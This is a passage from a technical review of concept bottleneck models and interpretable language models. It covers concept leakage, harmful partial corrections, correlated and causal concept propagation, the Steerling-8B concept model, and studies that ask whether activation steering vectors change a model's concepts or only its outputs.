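| Coloured 3D shapes | 46% | 18% | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Everyday photographs | 20% | 19% | 18% | 74% | 71% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 78% | 74% |
| Animals | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91% | 89% |

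On the photographs, the bottleneck contained almost as much hidden information as an ordinary network. It also retained details useless for the task, such as the orientation of the 3D shapes.

Their remedy, the minimal bottleneck, predicts each score from the concept's true value alone during training and adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the prediction and the score. This pulls the scores of all black-winged birds towards 3 and those of all other birds towards −3, so a person can set the concept by using one of these two numbers. The table shows results for the strongest penalty they tried. With weaker penalties, the minimal bottleneck improved more with corrections than any other design they compared, while the standard one sometimes made more errors as they corrected more concepts. The remedy removed the leakage on the simple images but only part of it on the photographs.

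The test can also miss leakage. With the weakest penalty, the scores for the 3D shapes revealed only 2.5% about the held-back colours. Yet the model classified every shape correctly, while the concepts alone allow about 30% accuracy, so the answer itself must have leaked through the scores.

Even accurate concept scores may not depend on the right part of the picture. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) covered the relevant parts of a bird in a photograph. The scores for several of the hidden attributes rose, and the model still named the species correctly.

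Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage because hardly any list of concepts is complete. A model with no concept for scales, for example, can't identify reptiles unless it gets the information some other way. Many designs therefore add a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that the predictor also receives. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such leakage is benign if the model still improves when people correct its concepts, and trains for this by including the error the model makes when every concept has its true value. However, the output then no longer depends on the named concepts alone. Kalampalikis and colleagues limit this dependence on the side channel by switching it off at random during training, which forces the model to use its concepts where it can. Switching it off more often made the model gain more from corrections.

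### Correcting some concepts and not others

Checking all 112 attributes of a bird is impractical, so people correct a few concepts and leave the rest. This can make the prediction worse even without leakage. Suppose an X-ray model adds up its scores for joint narrowing and bone spurs, and it has scored the narrowing one grade too high and the spurs one grade too low. The errors cancel, so a radiologist who corrects only the narrowing makes a correct total wrong.

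Over many patients, the harm depends on how the errors go together. If the two errors average zero, have typical sizes $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and have correlation $\rho$, the expected squared error of the sum is

$$\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

Correcting the first concept leaves $\sigma_2^2$, which is larger than before if $\rho < -\sigma_1/(2\sigma_2)$. For errors of equal size, the threshold is −0.5. Joint training makes such cancelling errors more likely because it rewards a correct total even when the individual concepts are wrong.

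Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm of a set of corrections as the resulting increase in average task error. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even in a model that comes arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage. In the model they construct, the side channel stays fixed while the concept changes, so the correction moves the error elsewhere instead of removing it. In experiments, training on fully corrected examples reduced the harm of correcting every concept but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting only a few. They therefore added a penalty for each step at which one more correction increases the error. Combining this penalty with the training made harm from corrections much rarer and smaller. Harm was greater when the list of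 concepts was less complete.

The order of corrections also matters. A common rule is to ask first about the concept whose probability is closest to 50%. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that this worked far better than a random order on the bird photographs. But because the rule puts uncertain concepts first, a concept that the model has confidently got wrong will come up late.

These experiments also assume that the person is always right. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark in which models classify pictures of robots, tests imperfect corrections as well. A standard bottleneck scored 84% without corrections. Correcting at most one concept per robot raised this to 95% with perfect corrections, 90% with an expert's and 85% with a language model's. An energy-based bottleneck, which scores how well concepts and answers fit together, fell from 87% to 83% even with perfect corrections.

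### When one correction changes other concepts

If the warbler's primary colour is yellow, its crown is probably yellow as well. A standard intervention changes only the concept that the person sets. A propagating intervention also updates related concepts, so the person doesn't have to correct them one at a time.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues do this with a joint normal distribution. Instead of a single score for each concept, their stochastic bottleneck predicts an expected score $\mu_i$ for each one and a table of how the scores vary together. When a person moves the score of concept $i$ to $\eta_i'$, the expected score of concept $j$ becomes

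$$\mu_j + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_i}\,(\eta_i' - \mu_i),$$

where $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations of the two scores and $\rho$ is their correlation. With variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, raising "yellow primary colour" by 2 raises the expected score of "yellow crown" by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If the crown started at −1, it is now at 0.6, which takes it from a probability of about 27% to about 65%. With a correlation of −0.8 it would have fallen by 1.6, and with no correlation it would have stayed put.

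The full formula also avoids counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a person raises both "yellow primary colour" and "yellow breast" by 2, and these two concepts and "yellow crown" all have correlations of 0.8 with one another. "Yellow crown" then rises by about 1.8, rather than 3.2, because the breast colour adds little information beyond the primary colour.

Propagation makes the choice of target score more important, because an excessive push now spreads to other concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues replace the percentile rule with a search within the range of scores that are plausible under the model, and allow movement only in the direction of the correction. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) added the table of correlations to an already trained bird model. This took about 12 minutes, compared with over two hours for training a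 stochastic model from scratch. Accuracy was about as good when averaged over all numbers of corrections. Switching the addition off restores the original model exactly.

#### Following a causal graph

In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) arrange concepts in a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and compute each concept from its direct causes. In a medical example, an arrow might run from "smoker" to "bronchitis" and another from "bronchitis" to "shortness of breath". Setting "bronchitis" changes the estimate for "shortness of breath" but not for "smoker", because changing an effect does not change its cause, even when the two are correlated.

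Fixing one concept in the graph can also block another concept's influence. One experiment used an invented, biased hiring rule in which attractiveness affected whether an applicant counted as qualified, which in turn affected whether the applicant should get the job. Once the researchers fixed "qualified", attractiveness had no effect on the decision in their model. In three other bottleneck designs, attractiveness still shifted the decision by 12 to 22 percentage points, because those designs connect every concept directly to the answer.

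All this depends on having the right graph. De Felice and colleagues learn theirs from data and use a language model to decide the direction of uncertain arrows. Their method got 7 links wrong on a benchmark with 17 true links, and 22 wrong on a larger one with 66. The graph also cannot contain loops. Kalampalikis and colleagues found that this made the method unusable for their bird attributes, whose correlations run both ways.

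#### Reweighting typical combinations

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, explains correlations by hidden types. People who wear earrings often wear a necklace too, but neither causes the other, since both are typical of someone who has dressed up. The model learns a number of such types without labels, each with its own probability for every concept. When a person sets a concept, Bayes' rule makes the types that fit it more likely:

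$$\text{new weight of a type} \propto \text{old weight} \times \text{probability of the set value under that type}.$$

Suppose there are two equally weighted types, dressed-up and casual, and each item has a probability of 90% in the first and 10% in the second. Setting "earrings" to true raises the weight of "dressed-up" to 90%. The probability of a necklace then rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If the person then says there is no necklace, the weights return to 50% each. The update is exact and needs no target score.

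On the bird photographs, five corrections raised the accuracy of Park's model to 96.9%, compared with 87.5% for a stochastic bottleneck and 76.8% for a hard one without propagation. All three had started between 67% and 73%. However, this dataset favors propagation because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, so a few correct answers nearly identify the species and therefore the remaining attributes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 892 concepts, accuracy averaged over all numbers of corrections was 51% for Park's model, 48% for the stochastic one and 45% for the hard one. The stochastic model lost accuracy after the first few corrections. Park attributes this to large changes to very uncertain concepts, which can shift other concepts in the wrong direction.

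### Fault or proper consequence

Whether a second concept should change when a person sets the first depends on what the person means. They may be correcting a reading of the picture, or asking what would happen if the picture were different. If they correct a reading to show that a patient has bronchitis, the estimate for "smoker" should rise, because patients with bronchitis are more likely to be smokers. If they are instead imagining giving the patient bronchitis, the estimate should stay the same, because that would not make the patient a smoker.

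| Concept set | What else changes | Correcting a reading | Imagining a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No electrical equipment | No circuit breaker | Proper | Proper |
| Smoker | Bronchitis more likely | Proper | Proper |
| Bronchitis | Smoker more likely | Proper | Fault |
| Earrings | Necklace more likely | Proper | Fault |
| Object colour | Floor colour hidden in the same score | Fault | Fault |

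The top row concerns a logical relation between concepts. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model mistakes a locker room for a server room. Correcting "electrical equipment" fixes the answer only if the model also updates "circuit breaker", which is a kind of electrical equipment.

The stochastic and latent-class designs therefore suit correcting readings, while the causal graph suits imagining changes. De Felice and colleagues nevertheless tested their causal-graph model with corrections, and measured accuracy only on concepts downstream of the ones they set. A correction to "bronchitis" is also evidence about the upstream concept "smoker", but their model does not use that evidence.

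Even for corrections, a learned correlation is a reliable guide only while it holds. De Felice and colleagues trained models on images in which all odd digits were green, then tested them on images in which all even digits were green. If a model uses the learned correlation to update other concepts, correcting the colour in a test image would push its estimate of whether the digit is odd or even in the wrong direction.

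Koh and colleagues specify that they change the model's estimate of a concept, not the concept in the world. For example, swelling may occur with arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's estimate of swelling can then improve a diagnosis, even though reducing the swelling in the patient's knee would not cure the arthritis.

A person who sets "formality" in a language model is requesting a different text, not correcting a value as the birdwatcher does, because the reply doesn't exist yet and has no true value to correct. The reply should have fewer contractions, because that is part of writing formally. Longer sentences may only have accompanied formality in the training text, but a model that propagates every correlation would produce them too.

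## Language models built around named concepts

A bird classifier can work with 112 concepts because its only task is to identify the species. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and no list of named concepts can determine every choice. "Formality" may help decide between "purchase" and "buy", but not between "the" and "a". A language model built around concepts therefore needs a side channel for information the concepts don't capture, and its designers have to prevent that channel from carrying the concepts too.

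In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) retrained Llama 3 8B with two layers side by side, one with a number for each concept and one with unnamed numbers. They trained a small classifier to read the concept from the unnamed layer, while training that layer to make the classifier fail. Then they set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, and had the model write without a prompt. Across four datasets, 76–95% of the texts showed the chosen concept, compared with 21–69% when they didn't train the unnamed layer against the classifier. Each model had between 2 and 14 concepts, such as "sports news".

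Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Guide Labs released in February 2026, has 33,732 named concepts. Madsen and colleagues trained it around these concepts from the start.

### Where the concepts come from

No suitable list of concepts existed, so the researchers had a language model from Mistral write short tags for 44 million passages of text, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. They grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had the Mistral model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then used the finished list to label 11 billion passages of training text.

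Nearly all the concepts are topics, and 38% of them belong to science. Only about 80 describe tone, so a user who wants a more formal reply has few to choose from.

In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted the words typical of each concept. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The labels on individual passages are less reliable. On text held back from training, the Mistral model rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

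### Known, unknown and residual

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in over many steps, in whatever order it is most confident, where an ordinary model writes from left to right. At each position it computes a final activation $h$, as other transformers do, and then splits it into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

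Here $k_i$ is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, that known concept $i$ is present, and $K_i$ is that concept's embedding, a learned list of numbers the same length as $h$. The second sum does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels and which the model learns during training. The residual $\varepsilon$ is the part of $h$ that neither sum accounts for.

The logit of token $y$ is $h \cdot w_y$, and multiplying out the sum gives

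$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot w_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot w_y) + \varepsilon \cdot w_y.$$

If the logit of "deposit" is 9, for instance, the concept of tenancy law might contribute 4, other known concepts 1, unknown concepts 3 and the residual 1. In the later stages of training, the researchers limited each prediction to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts so that the list of contributions would be short enough to read.

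The sum is exact because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, and it would be just as exact if the concepts were meaningless. The size of each part's contribution is more informative. Madsen and colleagues add up the sizes of the three contributions and find that the known and unknown concepts together account for 88% of the total. This figure doesn't separate out the known concepts, which are the only ones with names a user can look up in advance. Some unknown concepts can be named afterwards: Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages.

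*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) reported that an earlier version, which had no residual, was almost as accurate as ordinary models of the same size. This is hard to reconcile with a later trial by Madsen and colleagues, in which a smaller model trained without the residual scored about 31% on a test of choosing plausible endings, compared with 36% for one that had it. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), removing it from the finished model makes little difference on several benchmarks.

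When the residual is kept, setting a concept works like clamping an SAE feature. Replacing the estimate $k_c$ with a value $t$ adds $(t - k_c)\,K_c$ to the final activation. It also has the same weakness, because the unknown concepts and the residual still vary with the text and may carry some of the same information as the concept being set. Unlike SAE features, these concepts were named first, and the model learned to make its predictions through their directions.

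A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts don't affect its output. The formula for the logits answers part of this objection, because an active concept changes the logits by a known amount. But that amount may be small, and the concept's name may not describe everything its embedding does.

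### Steering towards a concept

To steer Steerling towards a concept, the researchers mostly leave $k_c$ alone and add a vector earlier in the computation:

1. Take the concept's embedding $K_c$ and divide it by its length, which gives a direction $e_c$ of length one.
2. Find the token whose logit this direction raises most, and call the increase the peak: $\text{peak}(e_c) = \max_y\, e_c \cdot w_y$.
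3. Choose a target $\tau$, the same for all concepts, and set the strength to $\gamma = \tau / \text{peak}(e_c)$.
4. At a chosen layer and every layer after it, add $\gamma e_c$ to the activation at each position that is still masked.
5. Let the model estimate its concepts from the changed activation and compute the logits as usual.

Steps 2 and 3 adjust the strength for each concept, because a given strength has very different effects for different concepts. If the target is 4, a concept with a peak of 2 gets a strength of 2, and one with a peak of 0.5 gets a strength of 8. Adding either scaled vector once to the final activation would raise the logit of the token it promotes most by exactly 4, which multiplies that token's odds against an unaffected token by about 55.

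The calibration is approximate in practice. The model adds the vector at several layers, so its effect accumulates and passes through non-linear steps that the peak does not reflect. Two concepts with the same peak can also differ in total effect, since one may raise a single token by 4 while the other raises that token by 4 and two hundred more by nearly as much.

This is activation steering, except that nobody has to collect formal and informal texts to find the direction. Madsen and colleagues argue that an embedding the model already uses should steer better than one that researchers estimate afterwards. But the model uses $K_c$ to write a concept into its output, and detects the concept with a separate part of the network, which works like a probe. The first stage of training did not require this detector to respond when $K_c$ was added to an activation, and for about a third of the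 less frequent concepts it did not respond, however strongly $K_c$ was added.

### Steering away from a concept

Suppressing a concept by subtracting its effect from the logits also raises the logits of tokens that the concept's direction lowers. When the researchers subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the model became more likely to produce the unrelated words "problem" and "breakpoints".

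Their solution is a gate. If $a_y = e_c \cdot w_y$ is the concept's effect on token $y$ and $s$ is the strength of suppression, the new logit is

$$\ell_y - s \cdot \text{ReLU}(a_y),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. With invented effects and a strength of 2, the logits change as follows.

| Token | Concept's effect | Plain subtraction | With the gate |
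|---|---|---|---|
| "publisher" | +1.5 | −3 | −3 |
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "breakpoints" | −1 | +2 | 0 |

The odds of "breakpoints" against "the" rise more than sevenfold without the gate and stay the same with it. The researchers combine the gated subtraction with an ungated negative push on the activations in earlier layers, so some unrelated tokens may still become more likely because of that push.

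Gated suppression subtracts the same amount from "publisher" whether or not the text is about publishing. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, describes another method, which sets $k_c$ to zero and so removes exactly what the concept contributed to the final sum. Nguyen demonstrates it on a question about a landlord who won't return a deposit, aiming for a continuation that doesn't mention tenancy law. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes finding the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for an explosive device, and suppressing them as a safety measure. The steering scores that follow are for pushing towards concepts, so they don't show how well either kind of suppression works.

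### How well it steers

Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and the Mistral model gave the result two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either average is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
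|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no control | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

On the pretrained model, steered text expressed the concept more strongly than prompted text but was much worse in quality. Prompted text also read better than text with no control, perhaps because the neutral prompt gave the model little to go on.

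The researchers attributed the poor results to the absence of injected concepts during training. They therefore included four short phases of concept injection in mid-training, which covered a further 150 billion tokens after the first 1.2 trillion. In these phases, they injected a concept at tokens that expressed it and trained the model to detect the concept and favour words typical of it.

Steering improved, but the practice phases explain only part of the improvement. In a trial with 10 billion tokens of mid-training, the concept score rose from 1.072 to 1.208 without any practice. Adding practice raised it to 1.244, a difference small enough to be chance in a sample of this size. Practice raised quality more, from 0.989 to 1.139. Most of the gain in concept score therefore came from ordinary further training, while practice mainly made the steered text more readable and had little effect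 on general ability.

Even after mid-training, steering achieves a harmonic mean no better than that of a simple prompt before mid-training, and there is no prompting score for the mid-trained model. The averages also slightly overstate steering's performance, because a readable text that misses the concept and a garbled one that hits it can average out to decent scores on both measures. When the researchers computed the harmonic mean for each text before averaging, the result rose from 0.843 to 0.963 with mid-training.

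The test provides limited evidence about controls like formality. Only about 80 of the 33,732 concepts are tone labels, so a random sample of 72 most likely contains none. The judge is also the same Mistral model that wrote the tags and named the concepts, so it may identify a concept where a human reader would not.

Nguyen used a different test, with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. Because the concepts and prompts differ, these scores can't be ranked against those in the table.

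### Capability and overlap

After mid-training, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% for Llama 2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. These older models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the gap doesn't measure how much the concepts reduce performance. Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training matched families of smaller models with and without concepts. The models with concepts performed slightly worse, and the difference did not grow with scale.

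The gap widened after they trained Steerling to follow instructions. On a partly different set of six benchmarks, it averaged 33.6%, while five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

Instruction tuning also increased the overlap between known and unknown concepts. The researchers measure overlap by how strongly the known and unknown parts of the activation vary together, with zero meaning no linear relation. The figure was 1.907 after pretraining and fell to 1.546 in mid-training, where they penalised overlap more thoroughly. It rose to 2.863 after instruction tuning, although the penalty was still in place. They don't know why, but one guess is that a question and its answer express different concepts, whereas neighbouring passages of ordinary text tend to share them.

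Overlap matters most when someone sets a concept to zero. Suppose tenancy law adds 4 to the logit of "landlord", and an unknown concept that is active in the same texts adds another 3. Removing the known concept leaves the 3 in place, so the model may keep writing about landlords. The other measures improved slightly: known and unknown concepts together accounted for 89% of the contributions, up from 88%, and the tokens that each embedding favours matched its name a little better. The published steering scores are for the base model, which only continues text, so how well the concepts steer the version that people would chat with is still an open question.

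### Combining concepts

Guide Labs' most ambitious claim is that built-in concepts can be added, removed and combined like terms in a sum. Nguyen calls this "concept algebra" and gives the example of a health assistant that has to offer medical guidance while considering the legal risks of its advice. The evidence for concept algebra is a demonstration. Each of Nguyen's 2,000 scored texts was steered towards a single concept, and Madsen and colleagues describe a method for steering towards several concepts but do not score it.

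To steer towards several concepts, the researchers add their embeddings and rescale the sum to length one. This also works against the claim, because each concept's contribution can shrink as more are added. With two embeddings of equal length at right angles, the component along each is 71% of the combined vector's length; with four, it is 50%. If one of two embeddings at right angles is three times as long as the other, the components are 95% and 32%.

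Calibrating the combined direction like a single one would restore some of the lost strength, but not evenly. Suppose the two concepts from before, with peaks of 2 and 0.5 and a target of 4, have embeddings of equal length at right angles, and neither affects the other's top token.

| | Strength alone | Largest effect alone | Strength together | Largest effect together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept with peak 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
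| Concept with peak 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The calibration stops once the strongest token reaches the target, so the first concept keeps its full effect and the second loses three quarters of its effect. If both concepts favoured the same token and had equal peaks, each would get half its usual strength. A user who asks for medical guidance and then adds legal caution could find that one of them has weakened, even though they didn't change its setting.

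Calibrating each concept separately and adding the results would avoid this. The effects on the logits would then add up exactly at the final activation, as they do for any two vectors in any language model with the usual last layer. Nguyen criticizes older methods because changing two directions at once may not produce the sum of their effects. The same criticism applies to Steerling, because it starts steering in earlier layers, where one vector's effect can depend on whether another is present.

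## Whether a steering vector changes a concept or only behaviour

Guide Labs decided what each of Steerling's named directions was for before the model learned to use it. Researchers with an ordinary steering vector have to reason in the opposite direction. They have a list of numbers that makes replies more formal, and they often conclude that they have found the model's own representation of formality. For a vector $v$ and a concept $C$, the reasoning goes:

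1. Adding $v$ to the activations changes behaviour related to $C$.
2. Nothing else about $v$ explains the change.
3. So $v$ is the model's variable for $C$, and steering with it is a concept intervention.

A variable here is a quantity that the model computes from the text and uses in later steps, as a bottleneck model uses its score for wing colour. Even if the steering vector $v$ does not change such a variable, it may still be a handle, meaning something a person can use to get more formal replies.

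Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that steering experiments establish only the handle. Such experiments measure how the output $y$ varies with the strength when someone changes the activation $h$:

$$p(y \mid \text{do}(h := h + \alpha v)).$$

Treating steering with a vector $v$ as a concept intervention, $\text{do}(C := c)$, requires separate evidence that $v$ corresponds to the concept $C$ inside the model. The vector might mix several concepts, be one of many that work equally well, or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the method supported.

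### An answer's meaning or its letter

Even the claim that $v$ changes behaviour related to $C$ needs checking, because many experiments measure behaviour by the letter a model picks in a multiple-choice question. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used NormBank, which labels everyday behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in their setting. They made difference-in-means vectors from questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. If a vector pushes towards "expected", it should now favour whichever letter has that meaning, but if it pushes towards the letter C, it should still favour C.

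| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Push towards the original letter | Push towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The figures are changes in log-odds between two answers, averaged over four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. The vectors appear very effective with the original lettering, where a push of 4.63 multiplies the odds by about 100. But under every new lettering, their effect depended more on the letter than on the meaning, and in two cases they pushed slightly away from the intended meaning.

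Gao and colleagues also shuffled the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. The effect weakened, but it followed a label's place in its sequence (C, Z and 3 are all third) more than the answer's row on the page. In one of the four models, Qwen, the effect in this larger test followed the answer's meaning more than the label's place in the sequence.

The vectors probably encoded the answer letters because the researchers read the activations just before the answer, after the model had seen the options. Vectors from the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, had 98% less effect on the letters. Ye and colleagues had found that the token just before an answer gives the strongest steering vectors. If the answer is a letter, part of that strength may come from the model preparing to write it.

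Steering sometimes follows an answer's meaning rather than its letter. With Social Chemistry 101, a set of statements about actions labelled bad, ok or good, the vectors pushed towards the right meaning under all five ways of reassigning the letters. Testing on free text avoids confusing letters with meanings, but multiple-choice results are a poor guide to free-text results. Gao and colleagues rebuilt three of the Llama 2 vectors of Panickssery and colleagues and had language models score the free-text replies. The refusal vector strongly favoured the refusing letter but didn't make the model refuse more in free text. The flattery vector failed on multiple choice but made free-text replies more flattering. Only the vector for making things up worked on both.

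### Other explanations for the change

Even when the changed behaviour does concern the concept, something else about the vector might explain the change. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that vectors for qualities such as correctness and safety mainly reflect which answer the model already favours. They made a vector by subtracting the activations after wrong answers from those after correct ones, and added it to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on questions about social bias and safety. The vector helped whichever answer already had the higher probability more than it helped the other, even when the more probable answer was wrong. This conflicts with the sum of log-odds from Bigelow and colleagues, in which a vector adds a fixed amount from any starting point and so can't favour the correct answer in some cases and the wrong one in others.

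A related experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests how the confusion arises. They trained a probe only on pairs of wrong answers, to identify which one the model gave the higher probability. On new science questions, the answer this probe ranked highest in a Qwen model was correct 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the answer with the most probable wording. Correct answers tend to be the ones a model would give, so a direction for the model's likely answer can easily be mistaken for a direction for correctness. The steering result itself covers one small model and two sets of questions.

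#### Many vectors with the same effect

A more general objection is that behaviour can't single out one vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short mathematical argument. A small change $v$ in the activation changes the logits by approximately $Jv$, where the Jacobian $J$ is a table of how strongly each logit responds to each number in the activation. Suppose there is a direction $v_0$ to which no logit responds, so that $Jv_0 = 0$. Then

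$$J(v + \beta v_0) = Jv + \beta Jv_0 = Jv$$

for any number $\beta$. Infinitely many vectors therefore have the same effect as $v$, and no experiment on the output can tell which of them the model uses.

The argument holds only for the linear approximation. It also requires a direction that has no effect for any prompt, but $J$ changes with the text, so a direction that does nothing for one prompt may matter for another. As evidence that such directions exist, Venkatesh and Kurapath show that activations vary along few dimensions, about 60 of 4,096 in Llama. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the remaining dimensions are the ones that have no effect on the logits.

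Their main experiment had these steps:

1. Make difference-in-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, from 50 pairs of prompts each, at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.
2. Draw ten random directions at right angles to each vector.
3. Steer the model on 100 new prompts, once with $v$ and once with $v$ plus a random direction.
4. Score the replies for the quality with a ready-made classifier, and compare the two sets of scores.

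They report the comparison as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. They treat values below 0.2 as negligible, and the mean $d$ was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the sum of $v$ and a direction at right angles to it still contains all of $v$, so we would expect it to keep working. The random directions also changed the output a great deal, in ways the formality score doesn't detect. In a separate check on formality, steering with $v$ moved Qwen's logits by 44 units, and adding a random direction as long as $v$ then moved them by 41. The experiment does show that a formality score can't distinguish a pure formality vector from one that also affects other things.

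Comparing vectors from two different methods could be more informative. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the difference-in-means vectors with the directions in which activations varied most. The two were often close to perpendicular, and for sentiment in Llama they pointed partly in opposite directions, yet their scores differed little ($d$ stayed below 0.27 throughout). But two vectors would also score alike if neither had much effect on sentiment, and that seems a likelier explanation for the Llama pair.

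### Features that detect and features that control

A variable has to both respond to the concept in the text and affect what the model does next. SAE features often do one without the other. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two separately for 100 randomly chosen features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they first listed the 20 tokens whose logits its decoder direction raises most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model continued the words "In my experience," and measured how much more probable the highest-ranked token on the list became.

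One feature in an early layer, active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of practically zero. Amplifying it a little did nothing, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair in a late layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

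Few features scored high on both detection and control. Features in the first half of the network scored high mostly on detection, those in the last third mostly on control, and many in between on neither. Both scores depend on lists of single tokens, so they suit a concept like "hair" better than formality, which a short list of words can't capture.

A feature's name, which comes from the texts that activate it, is therefore a bad guide to steering. When Arad and colleagues dropped features with low output scores, the steering score on AxBench rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. They describe the gain as two- to threefold, but they are comparing against the original benchmark paper's scores, which were lower than those from their own rerun without the filter.

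### States that no prompt produces

If steering set a variable to a value that the model itself might compute, some prompt should produce much the same internal state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that an exact match has probability zero. Activation space has infinitely many points, but a model with a limited context can read only finitely many prompts, so prompts can produce only finitely many of those points. The proof treats the distance between a steered activation and one produced by a prompt as a function of the model's weights. For the smooth functions that make up a transformer, this distance is either zero for all weights or nonzero for almost all of them. One example of weights for which the two activations differ therefore completes the proof. The proof also covers difference-in-means vectors, and even a vector designed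 to force a match at one token will fail to match at the next.

They also searched for matching prompts in three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. The search tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the given activation, then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations. With steered activations, it always failed at the first token, and the nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt.

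The theorem covers only exact matches. A steering vector a billion times shorter would miss the reachable points just as surely, though nobody would call its effect unnatural. It would be more useful to know how close steered states come to natural ones, which Mishra and colleagues leave for later work. In one relevant experiment, they put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour into the prompt. With many examples, the model behaved much as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. However, any long passage before a question changes the activations, so part of this distance may be unrelated to the behaviour.

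The Bayesian account of prompts and vectors describes behaviour. Mishra and colleagues present their result as a case against this account, but the result counts against it only if the account is also read as claiming that a vector has the same effect inside the model as examples in a prompt.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

There is a stricter test, called an interchange intervention, which replaces the chosen strength with a value that the model has computed itself. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines it with a base input and a source input. Applied to formality, it might go like this:

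1. State a hypothesis about which part of the activation holds formality and how the reply depends on it.
2. Run the model on the base input, a friend's message about a party, and on the source input, a solicitor's letter about rent.
3. Run the base input again, replacing only that part of the activation with its value from the source.
4. Compare the output with what the hypothesis predicts, here a formal reply about the party.

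If the reply mentions rent, the swapped part also held the topic. If the reply stays casual, the formality was held elsewhere or in more than one place. Researchers repeat the swap over many pairs and measure how often the model's output matches the prediction. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls this rate interchange intervention accuracy. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) uses such swaps to test proposed variables in language models.

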